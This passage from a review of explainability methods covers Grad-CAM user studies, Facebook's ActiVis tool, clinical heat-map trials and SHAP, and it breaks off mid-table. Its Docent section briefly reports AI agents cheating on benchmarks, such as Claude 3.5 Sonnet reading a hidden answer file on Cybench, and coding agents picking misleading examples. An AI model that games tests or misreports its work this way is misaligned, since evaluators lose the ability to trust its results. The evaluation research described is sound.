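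The difference between the two tasks probably comes from what people already knew. Most people can recognize a shoe or a bird but not a Gordon setter, and they do not learn to from a patch of colour on a dog's body. This fits what Jacovi and colleagues wrote about explanations for non-experts. A network that recognizes dog breeds is better at the task than lay users, as in the third stage that Selvaraju and colleagues described, and the heat maps did not make up for the users' lack of knowledge. Heat maps may still be useful for teaching, since the participants had only five practice questions with feedback. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research in which heat maps helped people learn to distinguish butterflies.

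Lack of technical knowledge does not seem to explain the results. In a smaller study with 11 machine learning researchers, those who saw Grad-CAM maps were right 68.00% of the time, and those who saw similar photographs were right 76.67% of the time. The groups had only five and six people, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether the usual automatic scores predict how useful a heat map is. These scores measure how well a map matches a box that a person drew around the object. One of them, the pointing game, counts a map as correct if its strongest point lies inside the box. Selvaraju and colleagues had used a version of it as evidence for Grad-CAM. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation between these scores and people's accuracy was at most 0.22, and in the other cases it was close to zero. People often decided correctly even when the map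 missed the object, presumably because they could see the photograph.

### Replies and the use of heat maps in 2025 and 2026

Heat maps may do better on other tasks. Nguyen and colleagues cite experiments in which highlighting helped people judge film reviews, recognize fake reviews and predict a medical risk from patient records. In one of these, by Bansal and colleagues, people did better because they accepted more of the AI's answers, right or wrong. Nguyen's participants also accepted more answers when they saw explanations, except those shown the map of the most prominent object. None of these experiments tests whether people can find a fault in a whole model by looking at many heat maps, as researchers did in the example of the doctors and nurses. Photographs of everyday objects may also not be a fair test of local explanations, and experimenters have since tested heat maps with doctors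 and factory inspectors, who know much more about the images they judge.

Researchers use the randomization tests as one check on new methods. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, describes both tests and names Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as methods that do not depend on the model. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the first test to an image classifier with heat maps built into the model. The maps changed considerably when the weights were randomized, and the paper takes this as a sign that the maps show what the model uses.

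Grad-CAM and several methods derived from it are still in use. *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) compares seven methods, including Grad-CAM, for explaining models that connect images with text. Participants marked the parts of a painting that they thought relevant to a phrase such as "convex mirror" or "Virgin Mary", then ranked the seven heat maps. The ranking measures whether a map highlights what a person would highlight, so a map that accurately showed a model relying on the wrong part of the painting would rank low.

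Some studies still ask people directly about trust. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with computer vision experience rated plain gradient maps from three networks, each trained differently. For each map, they rated how much they agreed that it gave enough information to understand the decision, and how much they agreed with the statement "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification." Such ratings can show which maps people find convincing, but not whether their trust is appropriate.

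## ActiVis: examining a model beyond its accuracy score

LIME and Grad-CAM explain one prediction at a time, but an engineer responsible for a model also needs to know which kinds of input it gets wrong. In 2016, engineers at Facebook could train a neural network on an internal platform called FBLearner Flow without writing code. They picked a ready-made procedure, pointed it at their data, and received summary figures such as accuracy and precision (the share of cases a model puts in a class that belong there). As with LIME's newsgroup classifier, a bad model could still score well, and engineers couldn't tell from a poor score what to fix. *ACTIVIS* (Kahng, Andrews and colleagues, 2017) describes a visual tool built for these engineers, who wanted to know when and why one model does better than another so that they could trust and improve it.

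### What the engineers were already doing

The project began in April 2016 with design sessions involving more than 15 engineers, researchers and data scientists from several teams. The sessions revealed two common ways of examining a model. Engineers kept collections of examples they knew well, with the correct labels, and followed them individually through a new model to check the results. This works when an example is easy to understand, such as a sentence, but not when it consists of thousands of numbers extracted from a user's data. Some researchers therefore preferred to compare subsets of the data, such as articles on one topic or from one period.

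Kahng and colleagues also drew six design challenges from the sessions. Facebook's models took many kinds of input, sometimes several at once, such as a post's text, its photos and information about its author. The training data often ran to billions of rows, too many for tools that draw a whole dataset. The networks had complicated structures, while many existing tools assumed a simple chain of layers. Engineers developed new models every day, so a tool that needed new code for each small change would have been impractical. The engineers wanted to define subsets in many ways, and they needed to examine single examples and subsets together. CNNVis, an earlier tool for convolutional networks, averaged activations over each class but did not let users feed in their own examples.

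Miller complains that researchers rely on their own intuition of what makes a good explanation. This criticism applies less to ActiVis than to most tools, because its designers consulted the intended users first. Those users were also best placed to act on what they saw, since they could retrain the model.

### The four views

ActiVis opens in a web browser once training has finished. It has four linked views:

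- The computation graph is a diagram of the whole model, with data flowing from left to right. Rectangles stand for operations and circles for the data that passes between them. Clicking on a circle opens the next two views for that point in the network.
- The activation matrix has a column for each neuron and a row for each example or subset. A darker dot means a stronger activation. Users can sort the columns by how strongly the neurons respond to a chosen class.
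- The projection shows each example as a dot coloured by its true class. An algorithm called t-SNE places examples with similar activations close together, as UMAP does in an activation atlas.
- The list of classified examples has a small square for each one, with correct answers on the left and mistakes on the right. The fill colour gives the true class and the border colour the predicted class. Hovering over a square shows the example's text, and clicking on it adds a row to the matrix.

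The program fills in a subset's row by averaging each neuron's activation over the examples in the subset. It computes SᵀA, where S records which examples belong to which subset and A contains the activations of every example, then divides each row by the number of examples in that subset. This takes about as long as testing the model. The program does it only for the few layers the developer has chosen. It lists about 1,000 examples by default.

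The design took twelve months and changed in response to users' objections. The first version showed the activations of only one example at a time, so users couldn't compare two. The second showed a block of dots for every operation, and a complex model could have nearly a hundred operations. Engineers usually cared about only a few layers, so Kahng and colleagues separated the diagram of the model from the activations. When one researcher asked for more detail than averages, they first responded with statistics such as the variance of each neuron. Other researchers warned that these could mislead because they might miss patterns involving many neurons at once, so the team added the projection.

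### Questions that begin with "What is"

Kahng and colleagues show how the views work together by following an imaginary user, Susan. She trains a convolutional network on a public collection of 5,500 questions, each belonging to one of six categories, such as location, number or description. The network takes words as input instead of pixels. Susan then examines its last hidden layer, the one just before the output.

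In the matrix, the rows for the six classes look clearly different, which suggests that the network can distinguish them. In the projection, dots from different classes overlap, which suggests that the network makes mistakes. Susan finds many mistakes in the "number" class in the list of examples. She adds two correctly classified number questions and two misclassified ones to the matrix, and their activations are very different.

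Many of the misclassified questions have the border colour for "description". Susan reads them and notices that they often begin with "What is". Requests for a description typically begin this way, but the answer to "What is the diameter of a golf ball?" is a number. She creates a subset of all the questions beginning with these words, and its row in the matrix has no visible pattern. She concludes that the network may not have learned to distinguish the different kinds of "What is" question, and trains more models with other settings, such as one that takes in longer runs of words. The story does not cover whether the new models did better.

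Susan found the most useful clue by reading the mistakes, which she could have done in a spreadsheet of questions, correct labels and predicted labels, without any activations. The row for the subset was supposed to show what was happening inside the network, but in this case an average is hard to interpret because the subset mixes questions from different classes. An invented example with two questions and two neurons illustrates the problem. In it, network A responds differently to the two questions, while network B does not.

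| Question | A, neuron 1 | A, neuron 2 | B, neuron 1 | B, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the diameter of a golf ball? | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| What is an atom? | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average for "What is" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The averages are identical, so Susan could not tell from the row which kind of network she had. To find out, she could use ActiVis to split the subset by true class and compare the two rows, or hover over the original row to highlight its questions in the projection and see whether they form separate groups.

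### Three engineers and their own models

Kahng and colleagues then watched three Facebook employees use ActiVis on text classifiers from their own work. Each session lasted 60 minutes. The researchers spent the first 20 asking how the participants usually trained and interpreted models, then introduced the tool and asked them to think aloud while using it. The researchers call the participants Bob, Dave and Carol.

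Bob and Dave were working on models that detect a person's intent, for example that someone who writes "I need a ride" wants transport. Both liked being able to compare their own test cases with other examples. Bob used the computation graph to find out where his model applied padding, the filler that engineers add around an input. He also saw that some words produced strong activations, while others he had expected to matter did not. Carol, a data scientist with a doctorate in natural language processing, found texts with very different content but surprisingly similar activations, and some neurons that did not respond at all. She thought different training settings might improve the model and decided to change them.

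These sessions are good evidence that engineers can use ActiVis on real models and get ideas from it, but much weaker evidence that it helps them build better models. Kahng and colleagues don't report whether Carol's changes improved her model, whereas Zeiler and Fergus measured the error of their image classifier after repairing it. Nobody did the same task without ActiVis, so Carol might have tried the same settings after looking at a list of mistakes. The participants were also talking to the tool's designers, which may have made them more generous about it.

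The one improvement the paper describes comes from a scenario illustrating how someone might use the tool, not from a recorded result. Kahng and colleagues composed the scenario from discussions with several teams. In it, a scientist called Alice works on ranking models, which choose content to recommend. She sees that many neurons are almost inactive, trains models with fewer neurons, and finds that some perform better. Kahng and colleagues planned a longer study of how ActiVis affected the training of models at Facebook.

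### Data scientists who misread the displays

People can like a display and still misunderstand it. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) tested whether data scientists could use interpretability tools to find faults. The researchers first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work, then planted some of these problems in 1994 census data, which a model used to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. For example, engineers often fill in missing values with an average, so the researchers changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average in the data. This made the model's predictions jump at exactly 38.

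Eleven data scientists explored the data and a trained model with one of two tools. Six used charts of a generalized additive model, which can show the whole model directly because it is a sum of separate curves, one for each feature. The other five used SHAP, the method based on game theory, to explain a model made of many decision trees. Both tools rank the features by importance, plot the effect of a single feature, and break down individual predictions.

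The participants answered questions designed to lead them to six problems. Kaur and colleagues gave credit for any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing, yet participants found only 2.5 of the six on average. Four noticed something wrong with age. Only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were the same category under different names. Ten doubted that a model trained on data from 1994 would work today, but the researchers had asked them about this directly. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6. One participant saw the jump at 38 and accepted it, saying "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Others trusted a tool because it was popular and publicly available.

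A survey of 197 people with machine learning experience tested how much the content of the charts mattered. It used the same data, models and tools, but showed participants finished charts instead of letting them explore. For 97 of them, the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they had taken in some of what the charts showed. But they were no more likely to mention suspicions about the data, the model or the tool, and they considered the model just as ready for use. Across all the groups, about two thirds of participants thought the model was ready, 14.2% were neutral and 18.3% gave it a low rating for readiness.

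Few participants could explain the score shown on one axis of each chart. Only 5.6% accurately described what it meant in the charts of single predictions, and only 1.9% did so for the other two kinds of chart. About half did not understand the score at all, and often took it for the model's prediction. The test was strict, because repeating the axis title did not count as accurate, and a person may be able to read a chart without being able to define its units. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that they had difficulty separating a general understanding of the charts from a deeper one. People did better with the additive model than with SHAP on multiple-choice questions about what the charts showed.

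Participants with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. However, experience correlated only weakly with confidence in the explanations (−0.17) and in the model (−0.27), and Kaur and colleagues had not planned these analyses in advance. Some experienced participants also relied on intuition and looked at the explanations only superficially.

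The findings do not transfer directly to ActiVis. The study's models were not neural networks, and most of the eleven participants did not know the census data, while Facebook's engineers brought their own data and test cases. An engineer who knows that "Let's take a cab" is a request for transport can check a display against that knowledge. But the columns in ActiVis are neurons, whose meaning is much less obvious than that of "age" or "education". One participant in the study complained that the charts seemed made for fast thinking, but "every detail about them requires that I think slow". The study had no group that worked without a display, so it doesn't show that the charts made people worse at finding faults. It does show that confidence and enthusiasm, the kind of response that designers collect in short sessions, can accompany serious misunderstanding.

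### Reading the transcripts of AI agents

Developers of AI agents now have a similar problem with scores. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, running commands and reading the results. Each attempt is recorded in a transcript, but a benchmark usually reports only the share of tasks the agent solved. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this score hides why an agent failed, how close it came, and whether it solved a task in an unintended way. The transcripts contain this information, but 100 tasks with ten attempts each produce millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

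Docent, a tool from the research organization Transluce, uses language models to read the transcripts. A user can open a summary of one attempt and click through to the passage it describes, or ask a question about all the attempts, such as whether the agent ever needed the internet and could not reach it. Docent then finds and groups the matching transcripts. Facebook's engineers had also wanted to examine both single examples and subsets, but ActiVis displays activations from inside a network, while these functions of Docent work on what an agent wrote and did.

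Meng and colleagues tried Docent on InterCode, a set of security puzzles in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's GPT-4o had solved 68.6% of them, with five attempts at each of 79 tasks. When they used Docent to group the reasons the agent got stuck, many of the failures involved software missing from the agent's computer. They installed the missing programs and turned on internet access, and the rate rose to 78%. The model was the same, so the original score had partly measured the faulty set-up. The model still failed all five attempts at 11 tasks. Checking these by hand, the researchers found that four were broken, including one that asked for the owner of an internet address that had since changed owners.

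Docent can also rerun an attempt from a chosen point after the user has changed something. In five of the seven remaining tasks, the agent succeeded after a hint or a correction to its code. In another benchmark, Cybench, a search for unintended shortcuts found a task where Claude 3.5 Sonnet had read the answer in a file that should have been hidden. When the researchers removed the answer, Claude failed ten times in a row. This tests an explanation more directly than ActiVis does, because the user changes the suspected cause and sees whether the result changes. As with ActiVis, though, the designers chose the examples themselves and did not compare Docent's users with people who read the transcripts without it.

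Government evaluators use similar tools. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, built a system in which language models review transcripts for cheating, because it judged that it could not check every transcript by hand. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes using transcript analysis to find problems that evaluators can fix immediately, such as a tool the agent could not access.

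A language model can make mistakes when it reads transcripts, and Meng and colleagues admit that Docent's summaries often contain false positives. Later versions let an AI coding agent plan and run the whole analysis. According to Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026), coding agents may misread data, make unjustified assumptions or pick out examples that support a misleading story, and the final answer shows none of this. Docent therefore displays each analysis as a series of steps that a person can inspect. Some steps are database queries, such as selecting 200 successful attempts. In others, a language model reads the selected data and cites the passages behind its claims. In a demonstration on SWE-rebench, a benchmark of programming tasks, Transluce reports finding cases of cheating in about 15 minutes.

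The user still has to ask a sensible question. Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, part of the tool's documentation, warns that a language model asked to compare two transcripts is likely to report a difference even if there isn't a valid one. It recommends such comparisons only for suggesting hypotheses. To find out whether one model spends less time exploring files than another, a user should have the language model assess each transcript separately and then chart the results.

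OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower than the earlier GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks. Transluce used Docent to trace the drop to time limits. The newer model ran out of time in 49% of attempts, compared with 29% for the older one. A developer who can wait longer for an answer might reasonably prefer the newer model, but its slowness is itself a fault for someone who needs answers quickly.

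## Heat maps shown to doctors and factory inspectors

A doctor using a finished model can only accept or reject its answer about one patient, whereas an engineer who finds a fault in the model can retrain it. Heat maps are meant to make the doctor's decision safer. If a map shows that a prediction depends on an irrelevant part of an X-ray, the doctor should reject it, and if it depends on the diseased part, the doctor can accept it with more confidence. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to design medical AI so that clinicians can review its logic.

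Professionals ought to be good at using heat maps. Radiologists know what a diseased lung looks like and inspectors know a faulty circuit board when they see one, unlike Nguyen's participants, who were lay people judging dog breeds.

### A trial with deliberately biased models

Jabbour, Sjoding and colleagues tested this idea in a randomized trial published in JAMA in 2023. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. They read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, though more than one could apply.

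According to The Hospitalist, clinicians judged the first two patients without AI, the next six with a model's predictions, and the last with advice from an imaginary colleague. For three of the six AI cases, the predictions came from a standard model, and for the other three, from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the predictions and 226 to see heat maps of the X-rays as well. For the biased predictions, the maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in the older patients.

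Without AI, clinicians got 73.0% of the diagnoses right (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 77.8%). The table shows how much their accuracy rose or fell from that baseline.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
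| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Heat maps reduced the harm by an estimated 2.3 points, but the interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Even a reduction of 7.2 points would have left clinicians worse off than with no AI. Most of the harm from the biased predictions came from clinicians accepting diagnoses they should have ruled out. This lowered their specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom they correctly judged not to have it.

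Jabbour's team had tried to make the faults easy to see. She told The Hospitalist that the maps for the biased models focused entirely on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the illness, and that the team had expected clinicians to notice and stop relying on the predictions. In the husky experiment with LIME, nearly everyone noticed the snow, but those participants worked in machine learning and related fields, and the researchers asked them directly how the classifier told the animals apart. Jabbour's participants had to diagnose a patient and were not asked to assess the model. The reason she gives in the University of Michigan account is that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means before it can help them.

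The trial was an online survey of fairly young clinicians, with a median age of 34. They make treatment decisions in hospitals, and the researchers acknowledged that other specialists might understand the maps better. Still, the trial was better designed than most experiments on heat maps, because it included people who saw the same predictions without maps and tested bad advice as well as good.

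### Circuit boards and lung lesions

A year later, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues reported much better results from two experiments in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024). They too compared people who saw only a model's output with people who also saw a heat map. Both groups saw the same score from 0 to 100 for each image, and a score below 90 meant the AI had flagged a possible problem. The researchers told participants that the AI could make mistakes but not how accurate it was.

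The first experiment took place at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. Forty-eight workers, with an average of almost 14 years' experience, had 35 minutes to check photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective. They could compare each board with a picture of a faultless one. The heat maps marked places where a board seemed to differ from a faultless one. In the second experiment, which was online, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one lesion. The heat maps in this experiment marked the regions most relevant to the AI's prediction.

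The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faultless items correctly passed and the share of faulty items correctly caught. A worker who approved every board would get 86% of them right but have a balanced accuracy of 50%.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
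| Defects or lesions caught | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Both improvements in balanced accuracy were statistically significant, and neither group worked more slowly with the heat maps. Of the factory workers who had the maps, 73.1% did better than the AI alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%. The workers without maps did considerably worse than the AI, mostly because they overruled it when it was right.

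The last row matters most for safety, but it is based on very few images. The AI caught 26 of the 28 defective boards (92.9%), and its balanced accuracy implies that it wrongly flagged three of the 172 good ones, for a total of five mistakes on 200 boards. The same calculation for the X-rays gives two missed lesions and three false alarms, or five mistakes on 50 images. On average, a factory worker with heat maps made between ten and eleven more correct decisions than one without them. About ten of these came from accepting correct predictions, and only half a decision came from overruling wrong ones.

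Radiologists who saw the maps overruled slightly fewer of the model's wrong predictions than those who did not. This comparison used only five images, so the difference could be chance, but it does not support the idea that maps help doctors catch an AI's mistakes. The maps also did not help radiologists find more lesions. All of the improvement came from X-rays without lesions. The published figures imply that radiologists correctly cleared about 68% of these without maps and 77% with them. This is a benefit because a false alarm can send a healthy patient for a CT scan, but it came from radiologists agreeing more often with a model that was right 90% of the time.

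Senoner and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one kind of task and one kind of explanation. They also note that 14% of the images contained a defect or lesion, a higher share than inspectors or radiologists normally see. They think this made little difference to the comparison, since both groups saw the same images.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how often the models were wrong. Senoner's models were mostly right, so a display that made people more willing to accept predictions was bound to raise their accuracy. Jabbour's trial separately measured reliance on a biased model, and there the same willingness did harm. When Jabbour's clinicians used the standard model, their accuracy was 1.5 points higher with maps than without, a much smaller difference than Senoner's but in the same direction.

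Senoner and colleagues suggest that the benefit was small in Jabbour's trial because clinicians also saw maps from the biased models and lost trust in the AI. Some may have lost trust, but clinicians with maps still followed the biased predictions closely enough to lose nine points of accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with a general loss of trust.

Factory workers overruled more of the wrong predictions when they had maps. One likely reason is that a missing component is visible at a particular spot, so a worker who sees that spot highlighted can compare it with the reference picture. If the two match, the AI is wrong, and the worker can tell this without thinking about how the AI works. Workers also have only around ten seconds per board, so it helps to know where to look. Diagnosing respiratory failure, by contrast, means combining an X-ray with the patient's history and laboratory tests,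 and the heat map covers only the X-ray.

The maps also required different kinds of reasoning. Siemens workers could treat the highlighted area as a suggestion of where the defect was. The clinicians in Jabbour's study had to notice that the map highlighted bone, conclude that the model had learned something irrelevant, and then discount a diagnosis that might still have seemed plausible. Medical training prepares doctors to judge a diagnosis, but inferring from a strange map that a model is unreliable takes some knowledge of how models fail.

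When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with people from Mechanical Turk who had no experience of inspecting circuit boards, heat maps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, almost as much as the 7.7 points for Siemens workers. Most of the benefit evidently requires only a reference picture and an indication of where to look, not expertise, although the researchers had expected experts to benefit by checking explanations against their knowledge of the product. The maps also did not lead radiologists with an average of 13.5 years in the profession, who ought to have been able to check the maps against their knowledge of lungs, to overrule more wrong predictions.

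### How well heat maps locate disease

A heat map is useful as a pointer only if it marks the right place. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2021), Saporta, Gui and colleagues tested seven methods, including Grad-CAM, on ten kinds of finding in X-rays from CheXpert, the collection that Senoner later used. Two radiologists outlined each finding as the reference, and three others outlined the same findings independently to show how closely two groups of experts agree. A program turned each heat map into an outline by keeping only the areas above a certain strength.

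The researchers scored the outlines in two ways. Intersection over union divides the area that two outlines share by the total area that either covers. If each outline covers 100 pixels and they share 50, the score is 50/150, or 0.33. The hit rate is more lenient. As in the pointing game, a map counts as a hit if its strongest point falls inside the reference outline. The two measures can disagree, as when a map for fluid around the lung scored only 0.078 on intersection over union but still counted as a hit.

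Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but it did worse than the radiologists on five of the ten findings by overlap and on seven by hit rate. By overlap, it did better than them on two findings, including consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung. Accurate predictions did not guarantee accurate maps. The model scored 0.969 for detecting support devices such as tubes, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, yet the strongest point of the map fell on the device only 35.7% of the time. The map scores cover only X-rays where the model had correctly detected the finding, so detection errors do not explain the poor maps.

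The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for lung lesions, the finding that Senoner's participants had to look for. It was also generally larger for findings that were small, irregularly shaped or present in several places. This may help explain why maps did not lead Senoner's radiologists to more lesions, although the maps in that experiment may not have been as poor. Maps were more accurate when the model was more confident, so they were least reliable on uncertain cases, where a doctor would presumably want the most help.

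Saporta and colleagues could not tell whether the models or the methods for drawing the maps were at fault. Suppose the map for a tube highlights an empty part of the chest. The model may be relying on that part, in which case the map is faithful and the doctor should worry about the model. Or the model may be using the tube and the map may be wrong. A doctor looking at the map cannot tell which is true, which undermines the hope, described in Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*, that doctors could use maps to see whether a model is focusing on irrelevant spots. Ridley, in *Solving the 'black box'*, quotes the research team's conclusion that the maps are not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

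### The argument about false reassurance

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, had already argued against relying on explanations for individual patients, because current techniques fail in ways that matter for decisions about one person. They also argued that hospitals should not require explanations as a condition of using a model. Advocates hoped that explanations would make health workers trust AI and show them how it reaches its decisions.

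When a model predicts pneumonia and its heat map highlights the lower part of one lung, the model may have detected signs of infection there, or it may have responded to a scar or the edge of a medical device in the same area. The map looks the same in each case. A doctor who already suspects pneumonia will probably take the map as confirmation and become more confident without having learned anything about the patient. Knowing that the method is usually faithful does not help much, because the doctor cannot tell whether this map is one of the exceptions.

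In a passage quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, Babic and colleagues say that explanations give people "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand the model better. *To explain or not to explain?* (2022) warns that clinicians may read cause and effect into explanations that rest only on correlations. It also cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognize. In the University of Adelaide's *Assessing what makes a reasonable decision with AI* (2024), McCradden and Stedman argue that a good clinical decision has to be legally defensible, and that clinicians must weigh many other factors even when they use an accurate tool. They call a requirement to explain every prediction "problematic" given the current state of the field.

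Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation instead of explanations, which means testing a model on data from the hospitals that supplied its training cases and on data from elsewhere. Jabbour also recommends checking a model for biased behaviour before deploying it. Such a test could well have exposed the bias in her pneumonia model, because checking its accuracy separately for patients over 80 would have revealed many false alarms.

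*Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) replies most directly to the critics. It accepts that they have valid concerns but argues that explainable AI is the main protection against losing control of these systems, which even rigorous clinical validation cannot prevent alone. The argument has some merit, because validation can reveal an age bias only if somebody thinks to check for age, and a hospital can't check for a bias that corresponds to nothing in its records. A developer who looks through many heat maps may notice such a bias, as Selvaraju and colleagues did with hairstyles in their classifier of doctors and nurses. This is a good reason to give maps to the people who build and test a model, but a weaker reason to show one to a doctor beside each diagnosis.

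Others think the requirement should depend on the circumstances. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* (2024), a review of the ethical debate, describes arguments that the need for explanation grows with the consequences of a decision and the degree of automation. Some ethicists would accept an unexplained model where there is no good alternative, for example in a region with few specialists. These arguments depend on the assumption that giving doctors an explanation protects patients, but the trials provide little evidence for it.

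However, the trials only partly support the critics. Clinicians in Jabbour's trial did slightly better with the biased model when they saw heat maps, though they should have done worse if the maps gave false reassurance. Radiologists in Senoner's trial accepted a few more wrong predictions with maps, but that result comes from five X-rays. It is therefore uncertain whether maps make doctors more likely to accept bad advice, but there is much stronger evidence that maps do not protect them from it.

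### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Developers keep adding heat maps to medical models faster than anyone tests them on doctors. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (2026) reviewed 14 studies of explainable models for breast imaging and found none that measured how the explanations affected the people reading the images. Five checked only whether the explanations looked plausible. In a separate benchmark described in the review, the strongest point of a Grad-CAM map fell on the lesion 41% of the time.

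In a recent experiment, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans, first without AI, then with the AI's prediction, and then with a heat map as well. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, rates the experiment as one of only eight studies with a low risk of bias, or 15.7% of those it assessed. The neurosurgeons' accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map as well, but the second gain was not statistically significant. They had already seen each scan twice before they saw the map, which should have favoured it, so the lack of a clear improvement is stronger evidence that the map added little.

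Some other studies report larger benefits, but their designs make the results hard to interpret. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), three radiologists read 912 CT images without Grad-CAM maps and then again with them. Accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and reading time fell by about a quarter. People usually read an image faster the second time, and no control group read the images twice without maps, so it is unclear how much of the change was due to practice.

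*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) reports that 50 dermatologists were better at telling melanomas from harmless moles when the AI's answers came with explanations than when they didn't. This is the right comparison, but the dermatologists again all saw the same images first with the AI's answer alone and then with explanations. Here the explanations may well have helped, because the researchers designed them to resemble a dermatologist's own reasoning. A second group that saw the explanations first would have made this clearer.

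*The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* (2026) describes a more favourable case, in which doctors screened retinal images faster, and judged difficult ones more accurately, when a model highlighted the regions with the most evidence of disease. The model was interpretable by design, so its highlighting did not have to be reconstructed afterwards, unlike a Grad-CAM map. As in the factory inspection, the highlighting showed people where to look. But much of the benefit of a medical AI can come from its answer. The same review reports that AI assistance raised the accuracy of physicians who were not eye specialists from 82.8% to 91.1%.

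On this evidence, a heat map adds little for most doctors once they have the model's prediction, though it can help when it guides a search for something visible. The newer studies do not overturn Jabbour's finding about biased advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), for instance, could not have done so, because it used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) included incorrect advice in an experiment with radiographers and students, but the participants used their own devices, which do not match hospital screens, and they were less accurate than the researchers had expected.

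Clinicians have given the maps mixed ratings. The 2026 review of medical imaging describes a survey of 97 clinicians, who rated Grad-CAM explanations as easy to understand and trustworthy. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* (2026), surgeons compared several displays and gave heat maps the lowest average score for satisfaction. One objected that "you know it is looking there but not whether it's confident about its predictions". Another complained that the maps highlighted the most obvious boundaries between organs more than the adjacent areas, where a surgeon is most likely to do harm.

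## Loan decisions explained to non-experts

Surgeons and radiologists can compare a heat map with an image they know how to read. Loan applicants have no such training, but even without knowing anything about machine learning, they can recognize and object to some faults, such as a model counting being a woman against an applicant. Loan decisions are therefore a good case for testing the common assumption that people who understand a model better will trust it more.

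The classifiers in this case work on tables with a row for each applicant and a column for each feature, such as age or education. The main experiment used a model made of many decision trees rather than a deep network. The charts don't depend on the model's internal workings, so most of them would look the same for a neural network.

### How SHAP divides a decision among the features

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a method related to LIME that uses game theory. They developed it partly because interpreting a model's output correctly "engenders appropriate user trust". SHAP builds on a method Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its players. It treats the features as the players and the prediction as the winnings.

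The calculation starts from a base value, which is the average prediction over all applicants. A program then takes the features of one applicant into account one at a time, and records how much each changes the average prediction. The change can depend on which features came earlier, so SHAP averages over every possible order. The contribution φ_i of feature i is:

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

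F is the set of all features and |F| is their number. The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, including the empty set. f(S) is the average prediction for people who match the applicant on the features in S. The factorials weight each set S by the fraction of possible feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Suppose a lender's model uses only two features, sex and whether the applicant has a degree. Half the applicants are men, and half of each sex have degrees. In this invented example, the model gives these probabilities of approval:

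| | No degree | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Man | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The base value is the average of the four, 0.35. The average is 0.50 for men and 0.55 for people with degrees. For a man with a degree, the contributions are:

| Order | Contribution of sex | Contribution of degree |
|---|---|---|
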